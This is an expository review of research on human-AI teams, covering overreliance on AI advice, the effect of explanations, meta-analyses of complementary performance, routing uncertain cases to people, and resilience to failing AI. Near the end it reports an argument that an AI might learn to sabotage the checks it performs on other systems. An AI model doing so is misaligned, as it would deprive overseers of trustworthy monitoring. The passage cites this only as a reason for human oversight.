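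The researchers conclude that explanations have two opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with these views followed wrong advice more often. After the researchers adjusted for both views, people who found the AI more transparent followed wrong advice less often.

This conclusion depends on ratings that participants gave after the tasks. The ratings of transparency and competence had a correlation of 0.77, so their effects are hard to separate. The direct comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence of harm. Receiving explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with switching to wrong advice, or about 0.3 more such switches per person over the 12 cars. This difference could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

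### When an explanation makes checking easier

An explanation can help people reject wrong advice if it lets them check the advice quickly. Suppose the advice is wrong 20% of the time, accepting wrong advice is as bad as losing 10 minutes of work, and doing the task without help takes 3 minutes. Accepting the advice unchecked loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, which is less than the 3 minutes needed to do the task. If an explanation lets the person check the advice reliably in 1 minute and do the task themselves only when the advice is wrong, the average time is 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. If the check takes 2 minutes, the average rises to 2.6 minutes and accepting the advice unchecked is better.

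Higher stakes also make checking worthwhile. Raees and Papangelis report that people overrely on AI less when a right answer matters more. For example, they overrely less when trying to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email than when judging the mood of a tweet.

Fok and Weld, cited by Mishra and colleagues, argue that an explanation is most useful when people can use it to verify an answer. This fits several of the experiments. The explanations of car prices described how the AI had reached its advice but gave participants no new evidence about the car. The highlighted words in the reviews could save little time, because judging a whole review took only about 17 seconds. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment provided outside evidence, and they reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

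However, an easy check helps only if people make it. A participant could have found the mistake about Brazil by doing one division, but people still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Most participants also did not open the links, although opening one added only about a minute.

If ease of checking matters, a heatmap should help a radiologist more when it highlights a metal token than when it highlights a sign of disease that the model has misread. She can see at a glance that the token is irrelevant, but she still has to judge the sign of disease herself.

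### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied such designs in 2021 and found, according to Mishra and colleagues, that they reduced overreliance but required more effort. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, while explanations based on features or examples had no clear effect.

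In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Mishra and colleagues, people saw the advice together with the task. This may have made explanations more persuasive, because participants had not yet formed their own opinion. But Matschak and colleagues compared people's first answers with their final ones, and explanations still did not clearly help. Asking for a first answer is therefore not enough to make an explanation useful. It also makes the person do the whole task each time, so an AI meant to save time saves little.

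### Explanations at moments of low or high trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied the explanation according to how much a person trusted the AI at that moment. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and confidence, and gave a final answer. The researchers then revealed the right answer and asked participants to rate their trust in the AI.

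When a doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, high trust was associated with overreliance and low trust with underreliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then showed an explanation supporting the advice when trust was low, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. The two acceptance rates suggest that persuading a distrustful doctor offers more benefit and less risk, because she rejects most right advice and accepts little wrong advice. When a doctor's trust is high, an argument against the advice can prevent more mistakes. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance.

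These are the best results across several experiments, which had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public in each group. The method also depends on knowing how much people trust the AI. Estimates based on behaviour alone were not accurate enough, so a hospital would have to keep asking its doctors how much they trust it. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a radiologist may learn it days later or never.

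### Why the results differ

Easy checking, a first answer and good timing do not account for all of the differences in accuracy. The relative accuracy of the person and the AI also matters. Suppose an explanation only persuades. It makes people switch to the AI's answer in an extra share s of the cases where they would otherwise have kept a different answer, regardless of who is right. They gain when only the AI is right and lose when only they are right. If h is the person's accuracy alone, the share of cases where only the AI is right minus the share where only the person is right is p − h. For a person who would otherwise have kept every answer of her own, the change in accuracy is therefore

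change = s × (p − h)

If a person is right in 75% of cases, the AI is right in 80%, and s is 20%, accuracy rises by 1 point. If a shift cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%, the same persuasion lowers accuracy by 3 points.

The main results are consistent in direction with explanations merely persuading people. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so persuasion alone should have had almost no effect on accuracy, and they found none. Mishra and colleagues describe their AI as more accurate than the average participant, and explanations raised accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the system was right half of the time on questions that fewer than half of the people in the pilot could answer, and accuracy rose slightly. Over 12 cars, Matschak and colleagues' participants abandoned a right answer about once and corrected a wrong one only 0.6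 times on average, so the AI was less accurate than they were. The group with explanations did slightly worse in that study, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Persuasion cannot explain this pattern, because people need information that helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The links to sources gave them some of that information. This interpretation is tentative because it relies on comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and type of explanation.

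## Whether people and AI together beat either alone

Explanations can raise a team's accuracy and still leave it below what the AI achieves alone. In Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment, people who received explanations decided correctly on about 65% of the listings, but the AI's advice was right on 75%. The result is a gain or a loss depending on the comparison, so researchers use two measures:

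augmentation = team's accuracy − person's accuracy

complementary performance = team's accuracy − accuracy of the better member

A hospital can measure augmentation to find out whether a classifier helps its radiologists. It needs to measure complementary performance to find out whether the radiologists and the classifier together are more accurate than either alone.

### Birds and hotel reviews

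*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people did several tasks, including identifying birds in photographs and looking for fake hotel reviews. The tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was equally accurate on each.

| Task | Person | AI | Team | Augmentation | Complementary performance |
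|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

The AI helped people more with the reviews, but the team would have done better on that task by always following the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and the team always chooses one of their two answers. Then both are right on 59% of the birds, and exactly one is right on 36%. To reach 90% accuracy, the team has to choose the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only one is right. For the reviews, exactly one is right in 48% of cases. The team chose correctly in only about 60% of these, while always following the AI would have been correct in 69%.

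This team can be right on at most 95% of the birds, because both members are wrong on the other 5%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the limit is lower. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models both the correlation between the members' errors and how well people sense whether they are right.

Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team that only chooses between its members' answers cannot beat a benchmark that takes the better answer in every case. The usual benchmark is easier to beat because it uses the answers of whichever member is better on average. To beat the stricter benchmark, a team needs answers that neither member gave. If a person values a car at $14,000 and the AI values it at $18,000, their average of $16,000 can be closer to the true price than either estimate.

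### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. They found 106, reported in 74 papers. Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes.

The researchers used Hedges' g to combine results measured on different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 percentage points.

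| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team with better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team with better member, person stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Team with better member, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team with better member, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team with better member, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

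On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The difference between birds and hotel reviews was typical, since teams did better than their stronger member when that was the person and worse when it was the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so a weaker person could overrule a stronger AI.

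Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, gave better results than tasks that involved choosing from fixed options. But they accounted for only about 10% of the effect sizes, and their average gain could be due to chance.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected augmentation or complementary performance. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give these features less attention. Their evidence is indirect, because they compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. A small benefit could easily go unnoticed in such a comparison.

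The average gain over people alone may also be overestimated. Less precise studies tended to report bigger gains, which can happen when journals prefer positive results. The researchers found no such pattern when they compared the team with whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

All of these experiments appeared before July 2023, and most did not involve generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss was no longer significant when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest that teams were improving. A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), does not support that. It combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

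AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this newer analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain. Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so for most of the experiments it is unknown whether adding a person improved on the AI's performance.

### What explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles in which separate groups of people did the same classification task with different kinds of support. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by an average of 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). The improvement was 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants), so most of the benefit came from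 the advice rather than the explanation.

Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. Adding an explanation had an average effect of 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The effect did not differ significantly between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

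The two meta-analyses are consistent because they make different comparisons. Suppose a person is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%, and people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. With the average effect Haag found, explained advice raises the person's accuracy to about 75%, and about one of those five points comes from the explanation. Augmentation is positive, but the team is still almost five points less accurate than the AI. Haag did not compare teams with the AI alone, so his results cannot show complementary performance.

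His comparison is the better evidence on explanations, because both groups in each study did the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues could have missed an effect as small as 0.09 in 2024. Their newer analysis found more augmentation in experiments with explanations, but it too compares experiments that differ in other ways.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Even when the AI is stronger than the person, the two together can beat either alone if the person decides only some of the cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave that verdict.

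The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote among five or six people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. When people decided those 280 and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The gain of 1.6 points is the group's share of the total multiplied by the difference in accuracy within the group (280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5)). The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave about the highest accuracy on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller. Other thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

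Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy compared with working unaided.

| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
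| AI's verdict | Better | No clear change |
| AI's verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better | Worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, the best result for those cases, but they also followed the AI when it was wrong. Only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. This fits the earlier finding that links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this improvement is modest, because the researchers tested nine kinds of help and the result (p = 0.023) might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The paper also reports 69.3% accuracy for people without help, but its separate figures for right and wrong AI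 verdicts imply about 67%.

When a larger group saw quoted evidence and voted on the uncertain sentences, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over the first round's 89.3% probably came from practice, since people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this group. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and routing the uncertain sentences to unaided people gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%. By then the quoted evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate.

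### Learning from feedback and dividing the work

Practice changed the results in Jain and colleagues' study, but most experiments give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

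Feedback seemed to matter most when people also received explanations. Complementary performance averaged a g of 0.30 with both, and −0.31 with explanations but no feedback. A person who sees the outcomes can learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong advice. A radiologist, for example, can learn to distrust heatmaps centred on a metal token if they repeatedly accompany false alarms.

The result with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the better results in studies with feedback may have another cause. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Feedback must also be accurate and prompt to be useful, which is difficult in a hospital.

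People in some experiments may have had no realistic way to succeed, however much they learned. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a benchmark for checking this: how well an ideal decision-maker would do by using the available information to choose between the person's answer and the AI's. If even the ideal decision-maker barely beats the AI, a poor team result is little evidence of how well the people performed.

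Experiments also rarely divide the work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned each a separate part of the task in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show a gain. In the newer analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found higher complementary performance where people and AI had divided the labour. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Jain and colleagues' study is more direct evidence because it compared routing with the AI alone on the same sentences.

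### Whether complementary performance is the right goal

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that a team can be reliable without beating its better member. If an AI never makes a mistake on a task, no team can improve on it, yet a person who always follows it will always be right. A team can also beat both members and still perform poorly. If a person is right on 40% of cases, the AI on 45% and the team on 50%, complementary performance is positive, but half of the team's decisions are wrong.

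The measure also requires the correct answers, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide whom to trust on a new film. A good average can hide losses for one group of patients. Accuracy also treats all errors alike. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors on 1,000 films, 20 of them missed pneumonias and 30 false alarms. With a radiologist, the team makes 60 errors, but only 8 are missed pneumonias. If a miss has a weight of 20 and a false alarm a weight of 4, as in the earlier example, the weighted total falls from 520 to 368, although accuracy drops by one percentage point. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

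Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report the resources a gain requires. In the rater study, routing with evidence raised accuracy by 3.6 points over the AI alone, or about 69 more correct answers. Five or six people judged each of the 280 uncertain sentences, at about 15 judgements an hour. That is roughly 100 hours of work, or about an hour and a half for each additional correct answer. This may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a routine check of a chatbot's answers.

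Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside its absolute accuracy, its stability after software updates and the training of its users. This seems better than using it as a single pass mark. It still shows whether the person's involvement improves or reduces accuracy, which augmentation does not.

### Testing people with a failing AI

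An average over ordinary cases also does not show what happens when the AI gets worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes measuring how well people perform, then lowering the quality of the advice and recording how much performance drops and whether it recovers.

Liu applied the idea to five existing datasets with 1,074 participants. In a chess experiment, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th problem. People chose good moves in 69.6% of the ten problems before the change, 20.8% of the next five and 32.8% of the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, barely changed, so the loss came from following the AI.

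Liu summarises such a result by dividing each later score by the original one and averaging the ratios, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. Here, 20.8/69.6 is 0.30 and 32.8/69.6 is 0.47, so people kept about 39% of their original performance. Ten problems are too few to show whether they would eventually have recovered.

In two other datasets, the AI was wrong on 5 of 24 cases. On those cases, misleading advice lowered people's accuracy from 51% to 34% when they judged art, and from 51% to 44% when they judged skin conditions. The people judging skin conditions had an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology.

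A person could pass such a test by ignoring the AI. In the art experiment, people who did better when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore requires researchers to report performance on both kinds of case. He developed the measures while working with these datasets, so they still need testing on new data. A hospital could test staff during training by mixing films with deliberately wrong AI outputs into a practice set.

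### When the AI is the stronger member

If the AI is more accurate overall than the person, letting the person overrule any of its outputs usually lowers accuracy. The person can still improve accuracy on cases where the AI is weaker, if the system can identify them. In Jain and colleagues' study, people were 7 points less accurate than the AI on the whole set of sentences, even when their answers were combined by majority vote, but 11 points more accurate on the sentences where its predictions were uncertain.

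Adding a person does not guarantee better results than the AI alone, even where the AI is weaker. *Confirmation bias* notes that in Liu, Lai and Tan's experiments, human-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone even on unfamiliar cases, where the AI was less accurate.

Routing by confidence also leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept, and the people in the team never saw those sentences. As the AI improves, the cases where people are more accurate may become fewer or different, so engineers have to keep measuring the accuracy of both the people and the AI.

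Jain and colleagues give reasons to keep people involved even if that group disappears. Some questions are about what people want, and an AI can only predict the answers. They also argue that people need independent ways to monitor an AI, because it might learn to sabotage the checks it performs on other systems. These arguments concern control and values, so experiments on accuracy cannot settle them.

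People are also needed to establish that the AI is the stronger member of the team. In the rater study, the AI's 87.7% measures its agreement with labels from carefully selected human raters. A hospital that lets a classifier read X-rays alone therefore still needs radiologists to audit it.
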